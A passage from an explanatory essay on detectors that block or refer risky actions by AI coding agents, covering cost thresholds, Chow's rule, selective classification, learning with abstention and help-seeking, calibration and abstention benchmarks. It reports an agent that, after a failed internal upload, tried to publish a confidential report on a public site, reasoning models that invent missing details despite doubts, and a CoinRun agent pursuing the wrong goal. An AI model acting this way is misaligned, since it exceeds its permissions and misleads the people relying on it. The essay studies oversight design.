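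Some of the second version's misses come from missing information. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the model's scores in a patient's first hour if the result of a standard blood test, the complete blood count, isn't available, because those scores are unreliable. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria for it within that hour and without a blood count, and Wong and colleagues left them out of the accuracy figures. Counting them as misses lowers the hit rate there from 60% to about 42%. Epic could instead have told hospitals to raise an alert for every patient without a blood count, which would have caught these cases but also flagged many patients who merely hadn't had the test yet.

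The four hospital systems also needed different thresholds to catch 60% of cases, ranging from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare. A company that copied another company's threshold for its coding agents might have the same problem, because the same score may not indicate the same risk at both companies.

The number of false alarms also depends on what counts as one case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospitalisations. Judging it once per hospitalisation, by its highest score, gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Judging the predictions hour by hour, as clinicians encounter them, gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one. Similarly, a detector for coding agents will look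 better if a company counts sessions with a correct block than if it counts every block.

### What each kind of error costs

Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm, and let p be the chance of harm in a group of actions that look the same to the detector. Blocking the whole group costs less on average than allowing it when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

or equivalently when p is greater than F / (F + M). For requests like Alex's, where p is 20% without further information, blocking is better if a wrongly deleted file costs more than four times as much as a wrongly blocked cleanup. Referring the command to a person has a cost of its own, which this comparison leaves out.

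For every 100,000 actions, removing auto mode's second stage would catch about one more harmful action and cause about 8,100 more false alarms. If each false alarm took half a minute to handle, together they would take nearly 70 hours. That is a lot of time to spend saving a file that has a backup, but it would be well spent if it saved the only copy of a company's customer records.

Irreparable harm makes M very large, which pushes designers towards flooding. For the catastrophes Christiano describes, which people are unwilling to let happen even once, any number of false alarms would be acceptable. The threshold falls to zero, and the detector must block every action it cannot rule out as harmful. How much harmless work this stops depends on what the detector knows. In the first table, a zero threshold would stop 80 harmless commands out of 100 if the detector had only the request and the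 command, 20 if it also had the owners' names, and none if it had the rule as well.

Auto mode comes close to a zero threshold for one category of action. Anthropic designed the detector never to approve data exfiltration, in which the agent sends code or secrets somewhere external. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the detector blocked it. Once outsiders have copied a confidential report, deleting the page doesn't undo the harm, so Anthropic accepts that the rule will sometimes stop legitimate sharing.

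When people can easily undo a harm, designers tend to accept more missed harms in exchange for fewer interruptions. Auto mode lets agents edit most files inside a project without going through the detector, since developers can review and reverse those edits with version control. Anthropic also made false alarms less disruptive by having the agent look for another way when the detector blocks an action, instead of ending the session. Even so, in a session of 200 harmless actions, the first stage alone would block about 17, close to the 20 blocks at which the user has to take over. The full pipeline would block about one. When no user is present, reaching the limit ends the run, so false alarms are more disruptive.

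Limiting interruptions can cause a detector to miss even grave harms. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) describes a hospital where an earlier alert had produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged from it. The developers chose a threshold for its replacement that was intended to avoid alert fatigue, and the new alert caught 76% of cases, short of their 80% target. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the University of Michigan paused Epic's sepsis alerts altogether in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many.

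Hospitals can also mute repeated alerts for a while, which reduces the number of alerts but can hide an important one. Tuttle and colleagues simulated a rule that silenced alerts for eight hours after each one. The AUROC of the hour-by-hour predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think early false alarms, which were common in patients who later developed sepsis, silenced the alerts that would have come shortly before sepsis began.

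## Abstaining and asking for help: what can be guaranteed

A detector that can refer a command to a person has three possible answers. With M and F still the costs of a miss and a false block, let c be the cost of a referral, and assume for now that the person always decides correctly. If an action is harmful with probability p, the average costs are

allow: pM

block: (1 − p)F

refer: c

Referring is cheaper than allowing when p is above c/M, and cheaper than blocking when p is below 1 − c/F. The detector should therefore refer an action when

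c/M < p < 1 − c/F

The detector should allow actions below this range and block those above it. This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970. If c/M and c/F add up to 1 or more, the range is empty and a referral is never worthwhile.

Suppose deleting a colleague's file counts as a loss of 100, blocking a legitimate cleanup as a loss of 10, and asking someone who knows the answer as a loss of 1. The detector should then refer any command whose chance of harm is between 1% and 90%. Alex's command has a 20% chance of harm, so the average loss is 20 for allowing it, 8 for blocking it and 1 for referring it.

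Chow's rule doesn't need exact probabilities, although *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that it does and that nobody has them in practice. In the version given in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), either error has a loss of 1 and a referral has a loss of c, so the detector refers any action whose probability of harm, p, is between c and 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the detector only has to determine whether p is below 0.2, above 0.8 or in between, so it doesn't have to distinguish 0.88 from 0.96. This helps less when a miss is far worse than a referral. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the lower cutoff is 1 in 10,000, and the detector has to tell a risk of 1 in 5,000 from a risk of 1 in 20,000.

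### When the detector knows only the base rate

A calibrated detector that has no information about the particular case assigns every action the same probability of harm, the base rate, so Chow's rule gives the same decision for every action. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, a referral has a loss of 1, and a false block has a loss of 10. The table shows the total loss of each policy over 100,000 actions.

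| Policy | A miss costs 10,000 | A miss costs 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Block everything | 999,000 | 999,000 |
| Refer everything | 100,000 | 100,000 |

If the penalty for a miss is 10,000, the detector refers everything, because 0.1% is above the lower cutoff of 0.01%. If the penalty is 500, the lower cutoff is 0.2% and the detector allows everything. The detector switches between the two at a penalty of 1,000. Changing the penalties never makes it treat harmful actions differently from harmless ones, so a developer could replace it with a fixed policy.

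Referring every action looks good in the first column only because the calculation assumes that people review the hundred-thousandth action as carefully as the first. Once referrals exceed the review budget, either c rises or the reviewers stop deciding correctly.

A detector that knows more about the case refers fewer commands. With the costs in Alex's example, a detector that has only the request and the command refers all 100 commands. It refers 50 if it also has the user's rule, 40 if it has the owners' names instead, and none if it has both.

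### Coverage and selective risk

Chow's rule starts from a price for each referral. Sometimes nobody can name one, because nobody knows how many referrals a lost database is worth. A developer can then set a maximum error rate and have the detector answer as many cases as possible within it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) compares the two approaches and defines the quantities that the second one needs:

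coverage = the probability that the detector gives a verdict

selective risk = the average cost of errors among the cases where it gives one

If every error has a loss of 1, selective risk is the share of verdicts that are wrong. A detector can usually lower it only by answering fewer cases. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) calls this the risk-coverage trade-off.

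For requests like Alex's, 20% of commands are harmful, and the trade-off depends on what the detector has.

| What the detector has | Lowest risk at full coverage | Highest coverage at zero risk |
|---|---|---|
| Request and command | 20% | 0% |
| The same, plus the user's rule | 20% | 50% |
| The same, plus the owners' names but no rule | 20% | 60% |
| The same, plus both | 0% | 100% |

Knowing only the rule or only the names does not reduce the detector's total number of errors if it must answer every time. If it can abstain, the same partial knowledge lets it classify at least half of the commands without error.

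When harm is rare, even a detector that allows everything has a low selective risk, so a developer should set a separate maximum for missed harms.

### Answering only when every possible rule agrees

The strictest target is a selective risk of exactly zero. *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (Rivest and Sloan, 1988) studies learners that are reliable, meaning they are never wrong but may say "I don't know", and useful, meaning they seldom say it. A teacher breaks a complicated concept into simpler ones and teaches the learner one in each lesson. Reliability helps because later lessons build on earlier ones.

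El-Yaniv and Wiener studied a general method for this, now known as perfect selective classification. The detector starts with a set of candidate rules, one of which is correct, and discards every rule that contradicts a training example. It gives a verdict on a new case only if all the remaining rules agree. The correct rule is never discarded, so a unanimous verdict cannot be wrong.

Suppose an agent sends requests to a company's server. Any rate up to some limit is harmless, and any higher rate crashes the server, but the detector isn't given the limit. Its examples are harmless rates of 20, 45 and 60 requests per second and crashes at 75 and 90, so the limit is at least 60 and below 75. The detector therefore allows rates up to 60, blocks rates of 75 or more, and refers everything in between. If someone reports that 70 also causes a crash, the detector only needs to refer rates between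 60 and 70.

If the examples are spread evenly and at random over the possible rates, the uncertain range after m examples covers on average about 2/(m + 1) of them. That is 2% after 99 examples and 0.2% after 999. For other problems, Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, reports a general bound from El-Yaniv and Wiener. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of cases on which the detector abstains is at most

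(1/m) × [(ln 2) × min(|H|, |X|) + ln(1/δ)]

where |H| is the number of candidate rules and |X| the number of possible inputs. With 100 candidate rules and 10,000 examples, the detector has a 95% chance of abstaining on no more than 0.72% of cases.

When this method abstains on a case, no other method that is certain never to err can answer it either. Suppose another method gives a verdict on a case where the remaining rules disagree. At least one of those rules gives the opposite verdict. If that rule were correct, the other method could have received the same training examples, so it would have given the same verdict and been wrong. This is the earlier argument about identical views, applied to training data instead of a single command.

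The guarantee requires that the correct rule be among the candidates and that the detector's view contain enough to determine the verdict. Alex's case breaks the second requirement, because the same request and command can be harmless on Monday and harmful on Tuesday. Once the detector has seen both, no rule fits the data. The situation is worse if it has seen only harmless examples, because all the remaining rules may then agree that the command is harmless, and the detector allows the deletion of the colleague's file with complete confidence. Perfect selective classification can therefore handle missing general knowledge, such as an unknown limit, but it does not protect against a fact missing from the view.

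Balsubramani describes a relaxed version for data that no rule fits perfectly. It keeps every rule with a low enough error rate on the training data and again answers only when they all agree. With high probability, its error rate on the cases it answers is no higher than that of the best candidate rule on those cases. This guarantee is weak if the best rule has no information about who owns the files.

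### When abstention never becomes rare

A small change to the problem can reduce this method's coverage to zero. Suppose the detector measures two things about each action, and some straight line separates the harmful actions from the harmless ones. In an example by El-Yaniv and Wiener, the harmless cases lie on one arc and the harmful ones on another, with a clear gap between them. Each new point on an arc sticks out slightly from the points already seen, so some line that fits all the training examples puts it on the wrong side. The detector therefore almost certainly abstains on every new case, however many examples it has.

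The order in which cases arrive also affects how often the detector must abstain. On the server, an agent whose workload grows a little each day would send 61 requests per second, then 62, then 63. Each rate is just above the highest one known to be safe, so the detector has to refer them all. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) analyses the worst possible order. With four candidate limits, an adversary can arrange the cases so that each one rules out a single candidate, and a learner that must never be wrong has to abstain three times. For N candidate rules, the standard guarantee is at most N − 1 abstentions.

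If the limit can be any number in a range, an adversary can keep this up forever. Two measures of difficulty capture the contrast with random cases:

- The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the candidate rules can label in every possible combination. It governs how many mistakes a learner makes when cases arrive at random.
- The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner by choosing the cases.

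*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) points out that the class of thresholds on a line has a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension.

Some problems are hard even with finitely many rules. Balsubramani gives the example of inputs with n yes-or-no features, where exactly one combination of features is harmful. In the worst case, a learner that answers only when certain has to see 2ⁿ − 1 examples before it can stop abstaining, which is more than a million for 20 features. A learner that may be wrong once can call everything harmless until it makes its mistake, but for a danger detector that mistake might be catastrophic.

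Elsewhere, allowing a few mistakes is worthwhile. With |H| candidate rules, the maximum number of abstentions falls from |H| − 1 when no mistakes are allowed to (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) when k are allowed. For a million candidate rules, that is 999,999 abstentions with no mistakes, 2,000 with one and 300 with two, so ruling out even a single mistake raises the maximum about 500 times. A company could accept a few mistakes for deletions with a backup.

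Goel and colleagues studied a middle ground between random and adversarial cases, in which cases come from a fixed distribution but an adversary can insert any number of strange ones. The detector may abstain on the inserted cases without penalty, but abstaining on an ordinary case counts as an error. If it knows the distribution of ordinary cases, its total errors over T cases grow only in proportion to d² log T, where d is the VC dimension.

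A detector does much worse when it doesn't know what ordinary cases look like. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* proves that for any α between 0 and 1, some sequence of T cases forces a learner to make on the order of T^α mistakes or T^(1−α) wrongful abstentions.

Ignoring constant factors, this 2026 result means that a learner that makes fewer than about 30 mistakes over a million cases must wrongly abstain more than 30,000 times. When α = 0, a learner that makes essentially no mistakes must abstain on a fixed share of all cases, however long it runs.

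These results mostly assume that the detector learns the right answer after each case. A real detector that blocks an action usually gets no feedback on whether the action was harmful. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (2026) addresses this situation with a weighted vote among many predictors, each of which may abstain. If the abstaining predictors hold more than a share ρ of the weight, the method abstains and learns nothing. Otherwise it follows one of the others and updates the weights. Compared with the version that always learns the answer, the bound on mistakes grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ) and the bound on abstentions by 1/ρ. With ρ at one half, both bounds only double, despite so much missing feedback.

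### Asking a mentor, and why it can fail

When one error can be irreparable, a system must avoid it throughout its deployment. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces T situations in a row. In each, it either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's chance of surviving all T steps is the product of the chances for the actions taken. The agent never observes these chances and learns only from the mentor.

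Even a low average risk per step can make catastrophe almost certain over a long run. An agent with a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe at each step has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving a million steps. Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret as the mentor's chance of surviving all T steps minus the agent's, and require regret to approach zero as T grows. They also want the agent to become self-sufficient, so that the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero.

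Their first theorem shows that for any algorithm whose share of queries to the mentor shrinks to zero, there are environments in which the agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe if it runs for long enough, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof constructs such an environment. Each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and the environment divides this range into f equal regions. The agent has two actions, and an independent coin flip for each region determines which is safe. The wrong action carries no risk at the edges of a region, but its risk rises to L/(2f) in the middle. Here, L limits how quickly risk can change between similar situations. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the agent can't use the answer for one region to infer the answer for its neighbours.

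Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 regions and 1,000 queries, and L is 1.

1. The queries reach at most 1,000 regions, which leaves at least 9,000 where the agent can only guess.
2. About 900,000 steps fall in those regions, and the agent guesses wrong on about half of them, or 450,000.
3. The risk of a wrong guess is 1/20,000 at its highest and 1/40,000 on average.
4. The risks add up to 450,000/40,000 = 11.25, so the chance of survival is about e^(−11.25), or roughly 1 in 80,000.

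This estimate uses averages, while the formal proof uses looser bounds. For these numbers, the bounds show only that the chance of survival is almost certainly below one half. As T grows, they show that the probability of catastrophe approaches 1.

The number of regions has to be well above the number of queries and well below the number of steps. With only 1,000 regions, the agent could ask once in each and never have to guess again. With a million, each wrong guess would carry so little risk that the agent would have about a 78% chance of surviving even if it was wrong every time. If the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows, the gap between queries and steps eventually becomes wide enough for such a number.

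An agent that keeps asking at a fixed rate does better. By the same arithmetic, one that asks on 10% of its steps has about a 73% chance of surviving the worst version of this environment, however long it runs. At 1% of steps, the chance falls to about 4%.

The theorem applies less directly to a danger detector whose safe default is to block, because in the theorem's construction either action can be the dangerous one. Such a detector could avoid every catastrophe without asking for help by blocking everything, but it would be useless. The theorem is most relevant where blocking can also be disastrous, for instance when it stops a database transfer halfway through.

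### What makes asking work

Plaut and colleagues also prove that asking can succeed under two assumptions. The first, which they call local generalisation, is that similar situations have similar safe actions. Let μ(x, a) be the chance that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x, and let π(x) be the mentor's action there. For any two situations x and x′,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

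So copying what the mentor did in a nearby situation is nearly as safe as asking again. This assumption is not sufficient alone, because the environment with 10,000 regions also satisfies it, but some assumption of this kind is necessary. If any departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues show that this is impossible to guarantee.

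The other assumption is that the mentor's policy is learnable. It must belong to a known policy class with finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if an adversary cannot choose the exact situations. The construction violates this assumption because the number of independent regions grows with T.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and usually follows one chosen in proportion to the weights. To keep mistakes rare, it queries the mentor at random times and reduces the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor. To keep each mistake small, it also queries the mentor whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the algorithm is about to take. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the regret is at most T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries is at most T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the number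 of dimensions needed to describe a situation.

Both the total risk and the share of queries therefore go to zero. But the exponent for queries approaches 1 as n grows, and an exponent of 1 would mean asking at a constant rate. The table sets all the constants and logarithms to 1.

| Dimensions n | Exponent | Share of a million steps on which the agent asks | Steps before that share falls to 10% |
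|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.833 | 10% | 10⁶ |
| 2 | 0.900 | 25% | 10¹⁰ |
| 5 | 0.955 | 53% | 10²² |
| 10 | 0.976 | 72% | 10⁴² |
| 100 | 0.998 | 97% | 10⁴⁰² |

These are upper bounds, and an agent may need far fewer queries if its situations vary in only a few ways that matter. But a coding agent's requests, commands and files seem unlikely to fit into two dimensions. For such an agent, the theorem shows that self-sufficiency is possible in principle but gives almost no indication of when it would happen.

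The model also assumes that the mentor chooses based on the same input as the agent. If a reviewer knows who owns the files and the detector does not, the reviewer may give different answers to two requests that look identical to the detector, and the theorem no longer applies. If the reviewer doesn't know either, the detector can at best match a reviewer who also deletes the wrong file. By asking for a verdict, a detector therefore learns what to do in situations it can recognise, but in Alex's case it would learn more by asking for the owner's name.

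### When actions cannot be undone

In the 2024 model, the agent's only aim is to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to an agent that must also do useful work, in an environment where each action affects what happens next and some states are inescapable.

Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem called Heaven or Hell. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent without help can only guess which is which. Under some earlier definitions of success, an agent that ended up in Hell would still count as successful, because its choices are compared with the best ones available from its current position, and in Hell all choices are equally bad. They instead compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned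 from the same starting point, so an agent that takes one wrong step falls short by nearly all of that reward.

Their proof starts with a standard learning algorithm that receives the right answer after every step. They convert it into one that receives answers only when it asks, then add a rule to ask in unfamiliar situations, which makes it avoid catastrophe. They also show that any algorithm with this guarantee in every permitted environment earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. If its catastrophe regret is at most R, it falls short of the mentor's reward by at most (T + 1)R over the whole run. Since R goes to zero as T grows, the average shortfall per step does too.

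The bounds on queries and on lost reward both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which improves on the 2024 exponent. With ten dimensions, and constants and logarithms again set to 1, the agent asks on 53% of a million steps, down from 72% under the 2024 bound. Reaching 10% would still take about 10²² steps.

Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use because it takes too much computation and assumes that the agent can measure perfectly how far each situation is from those it has seen. In their example, 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray normally carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a good measure of distance would have to treat the two spots as very different. Whether real models can recognize unfamiliar cases well enough has to be tested empirically. The theorem also uses the mentor as the standard, so the agent inherits any mistakes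 the mentor makes.

### Abstaining without a mentor

Often no mentor is available, as when a coding agent runs overnight. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can only act or abstain. When it abstains, it always earns 0 and learns nothing. When it acts, it can earn at most 1 but lose any amount. The agent starts with a policy that works in familiar situations, and its possible losses grow with distance from those situations at a rate of at most L. Regret is the reward the agent loses compared with always making the better choice.

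Without a mentor, an agent has to be cautious from the start. Liaw and Plaut prove that if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough to make the average distance infinite, an agent that always acts on its first step can have infinite expected regret. Standard learning algorithms fail this way because they begin by trying every option at least once.

No algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee a good result when every situation is far enough from anything familiar. Suppose that all T situations lie at distance T from anything familiar. In one possible world, acting always earns 1, and in another it loses about L × T. The agent can learn which world it is in only by acting, and in the bad world a single action loses about as much as the whole run could have earned. If it never acts, it misses out on a total of T in the good world. Either way, its regret grows in proportion to T.

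The algorithm draws a boundary around the familiar situations, at a distance of ln T for a run of T steps, and always abstains outside it. Inside, it divides the space into small cells and acts in each one until the evidence shows that acting there is harmful. The distance grows slowly, from about 14 for a million steps to about 28 for a trillion. If the situations come independently from a fixed distribution, the average regret per step goes to zero. The bound is again weak when the number of dimensions, n, is large, because its main term grows as T^((n+1)/(n+2)). It also worsens if many situations fall outside the boundary.

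Liaw and Plaut's agent is much less cautious than a perfect selective classifier, which gives a verdict only when the evidence proves that verdict correct. Inside the boundary, the agent acts unless the evidence shows that the action is wrong, so it discovers some harms by causing them. This is reasonable if those harms are bearable. Claude Code's auto mode relies on a similar assumption when it lets agents edit project files without review.

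The bet is harder to defend for catastrophes that must not happen even once. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that in their model an error is irreparable only relative to the length of the run, since a longer run could make up for any finite loss. Their measure of risk also depends on how far a situation is from familiar ones. A command to delete ten old experiment files is very familiar, so the agent would stay inside its boundary and delete the tenth file.

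## Whether models recognise what they do not know

Referring uncertain cases to a person would have saved the colleague's file only if the detector's confidence had been low on Alex's command. If its confidence is no lower on wrong verdicts than on right ones, referring the least confident 10% of cases prevents about 10% of the errors, the same as referring 10% at random.

### Calibration and ranking

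A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that verdicts with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. It ranks well if it has higher confidence in its right verdicts than in its wrong ones. It can have either property without the other. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) gives the example of a model whose confidence is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. This model is badly calibrated, because its answers at 0.8 confidence are always wrong. But if it abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.85, it avoids every error and keeps every right answer. A model that gets 70% of questions right and has a confidence of 0.7 on every one is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its errors from its right answers.

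A developer who checks a few answers can repair the 0.9/0.8 model by reading 0.9 as 1 and 0.8 as 0. The model that always gives 0.7 cannot be repaired this way, because any new reading still gives every answer the same number. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, says more generally that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors. If an adjustment keeps the scores in the same order, the same cases still score lowest, so at any given coverage the model abstains on the same cases as before.

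If reviewers have time for 100 actions and a danger detector refers the 100 it is least sure about, only the ranking matters. The detector's score must also be calibrated if it is compared with a cutoff based on how bad an error is relative to a referral, as in Chow's rule.

Developers can test a ranking by training a second predictor to estimate how wrong the model will be on each input. According to *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), if the best such predictor beats the model's own estimate by A, then bad ranking adds at most √(2A) to the gap between the model and an ideal one at any coverage. If A is 0.005, bad ranking lowers accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. This test could give false reassurance about Alex's detector, because a second predictor that reads the same request and command doesn't have the owners' names either and may do no better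 at spotting the error.

### Confidence in multiple-choice answers

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token. When it answers a multiple-choice question with a letter, the probability of that letter can serve as a measure of its confidence. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh tested whether this probability helps predict if the answer is correct. They used five sets of questions, two phrasings of the instructions, and chat models, which developers have trained further to answer users. The figures below come from a version of the study with 14 models, and a later version with 15 models reached the same conclusions.

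Most of the models were overconfident, and more accurate models were not better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, too weak to distinguish from zero. AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, did improve with accuracy (correlation 0.83). The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | AUROC |
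|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29% | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58% | 0.69 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69% | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | 0.86 |

Mixtral is an exception to the trend. If the trend continues, today's much stronger models should rank their answers better than any of these models, but their stated probabilities could be just as inaccurate.

Plaut also compares chat models with base models, which have not had the extra training for chat. Base models are well calibrated, and earlier research found that their calibration improves with capability. Plaut concludes that chat training distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it.

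Plaut and colleagues also showed that models' confidence, though distorted, can help decide when they should abstain. They gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty of one or two points for a wrong answer. They needed only 20 labelled questions to choose a confidence threshold, and abstaining below it improved scores substantially.

This result is encouraging for danger detectors, but 20 labelled examples would be too few. A model that gets a third of its questions wrong will make about six or seven errors in 20, enough to give a rough idea of where its errors lie. But if 10 in every 100,000 actions are harmful, a random sample of 20 has about a 0.2% chance of containing even one. The study also measured confidence only in single-letter answers. For longer outputs, Zenn and Geiping find in *When are likely answers right?* that more probable outputs are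 often more likely to be correct, but that this depends on the task, the model and the method of generating text.

### Questions without an answer

Every question in that study had a right answer among the options, but the input to Alex's detector did not determine the answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on problems of this kind in *AbstentionBench*. In one, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight, and the owner asks how much to give without saying what the dog weighs.

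The benchmark combines 20 datasets, which contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, ask for a personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. Others lack a necessary detail or leave the user's intent unclear. These last two kinds roughly match the missing facts and missing rules that limit a danger detector. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of the questions by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems. Another language model classified each reply as abstaining or not, and its labels matched human labels for 88% of a sample.

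The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Models abstained on nearly all of one set of famous unknowns and almost none of a set of medical cases. Larger models were hardly better. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters scored about the same on average.

Training models to reason reduced their abstention by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science questions, the subjects this training is meant to improve. That average covers only two models, a distilled version of DeepSeek R1 and one called s1.1, each compared with the model it was built from. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

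Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the rewards used in training make models less likely to abstain. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rewards a definite right answer. If every training problem is complete, a model is never rewarded for pointing out missing information. In their tests of Tülu, a series of models with public checkpoints from each stage of training, abstention dropped after the stage that used such rewards, which fits this explanation.

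The reasoning models often noticed the problem. They expressed doubt in their written reasoning, then invented the missing detail and gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. On these questions, the models fail at least partly because they don't use knowledge they have. A danger detector with the same fault would need a better way to turn its doubts into referrals, and more information about the case might not help.

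This fault looks easier to correct than a missing fact. A system prompt that described when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, but not much more often on answerable questions. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a different training reward improved abstention, and *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that a single example is enough to change when a reasoning model abstains.

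The models in AbstentionBench are now old. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight newer ones on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, once with the right answer among the options and once without it. When the right answer was present, abstention rates ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. The Gemini models abstained on about 6% of questions and the Claude models on 36% to 49%.

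Removing the right answer raised the abstention rate by only 5 percentage points on average, when it should have raised it much more. The increase was statistically significant for two models, ChatGPT Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points). Astra abstained on about 74% of the questions that had lost their right answer and on 63% of those that still had it. As a detector of missing answers, it has a miss rate of 26% and a false-alarm rate of 63%. These rates add up to 0.89, compared with 1 for guessing.

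That calculation is somewhat unfair to the models, because a model that doesn't know the answer is right to abstain even when the answer is on the list. Arctic science is specialised enough for this to happen often. But the comparison suggests that these models differ far more in how often they abstain than in how well they choose when to abstain. A developer who picked the most cautious model as a detector would mostly be picking a lower threshold.

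Models that read images and documents show the same trade-off. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), three such models almost never abstained on unanswerable questions under ordinary instructions. A system of several Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents abstained on up to 95% of the unanswerable document questions but correctly answered about 45% of the answerable ones. A similar system built on GPT-5 abstained on 75% of the unanswerable questions and correctly answered 57% of the answerable ones.

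Results are better when the model's confidence comes from checking the evidence. Another paper titled *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) tested six models on scientific claims, and abstaining on low-confidence cases substantially reduced errors for all of them. Its system splits a claim into the conditions that must hold for it to be true. A separate model checks each condition against sentences from the literature, and the system's confidence depends on how strongly those sentences support or contradict the conditions. A danger detector could do something similar with the conditions for a permitted deletion, if its view contains evidence about them.

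### An agent that asks too late

In the game CoinRun, the agent learned to run to the right-hand wall instead of to the coin. The game is convenient for studying requests for help because researchers know in advance what the agent will get wrong. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) moved the coin to random places and let the agent ask for help whenever its choice of action looked unusually uncertain compared with its training. The help came from a second agent trained with the coin in random places.

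The agent rarely asked for help when it reached the coin. It mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had run past the coin. Help still improved its results, but asking at random moments improved them significantly more, probably because some of the random requests came early enough to be useful. Deep SVDD, an established method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, did about as well as asking at random when applied to the agent's internal state, and worse when applied to the raw image.

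To find out what was missing, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the test levels themselves to decide when the agent should get help. A real developer couldn't do this, because it requires knowing the new situations beforehand. The program that read the image requested help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program that read the agent's internal state requested help mostly near ledges, on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the internal state did not represent the coin. The agent could earn its reward in training without tracking it.

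Czempin, Plaut and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with a stricter rule, in which the helper takes over for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. Plaut reports that the more sophisticated methods, including Deep SVDD and a method that compares several models, did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask. Two simple methods did better, one that asks when the agent's most likely action has a low probability and one that asks with a fixed small chance on every step.

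The fixed chance works because long levels are a sign that something has gone wrong, and the longer a level lasts, the more likely the agent is to get help. Plaut points out that this depends on the mistake being harmless. The CoinRun agent can stand at the wall until help arrives, but an agent that deletes files has already done the damage by the time the task runs long.

### Telling agents when to quit

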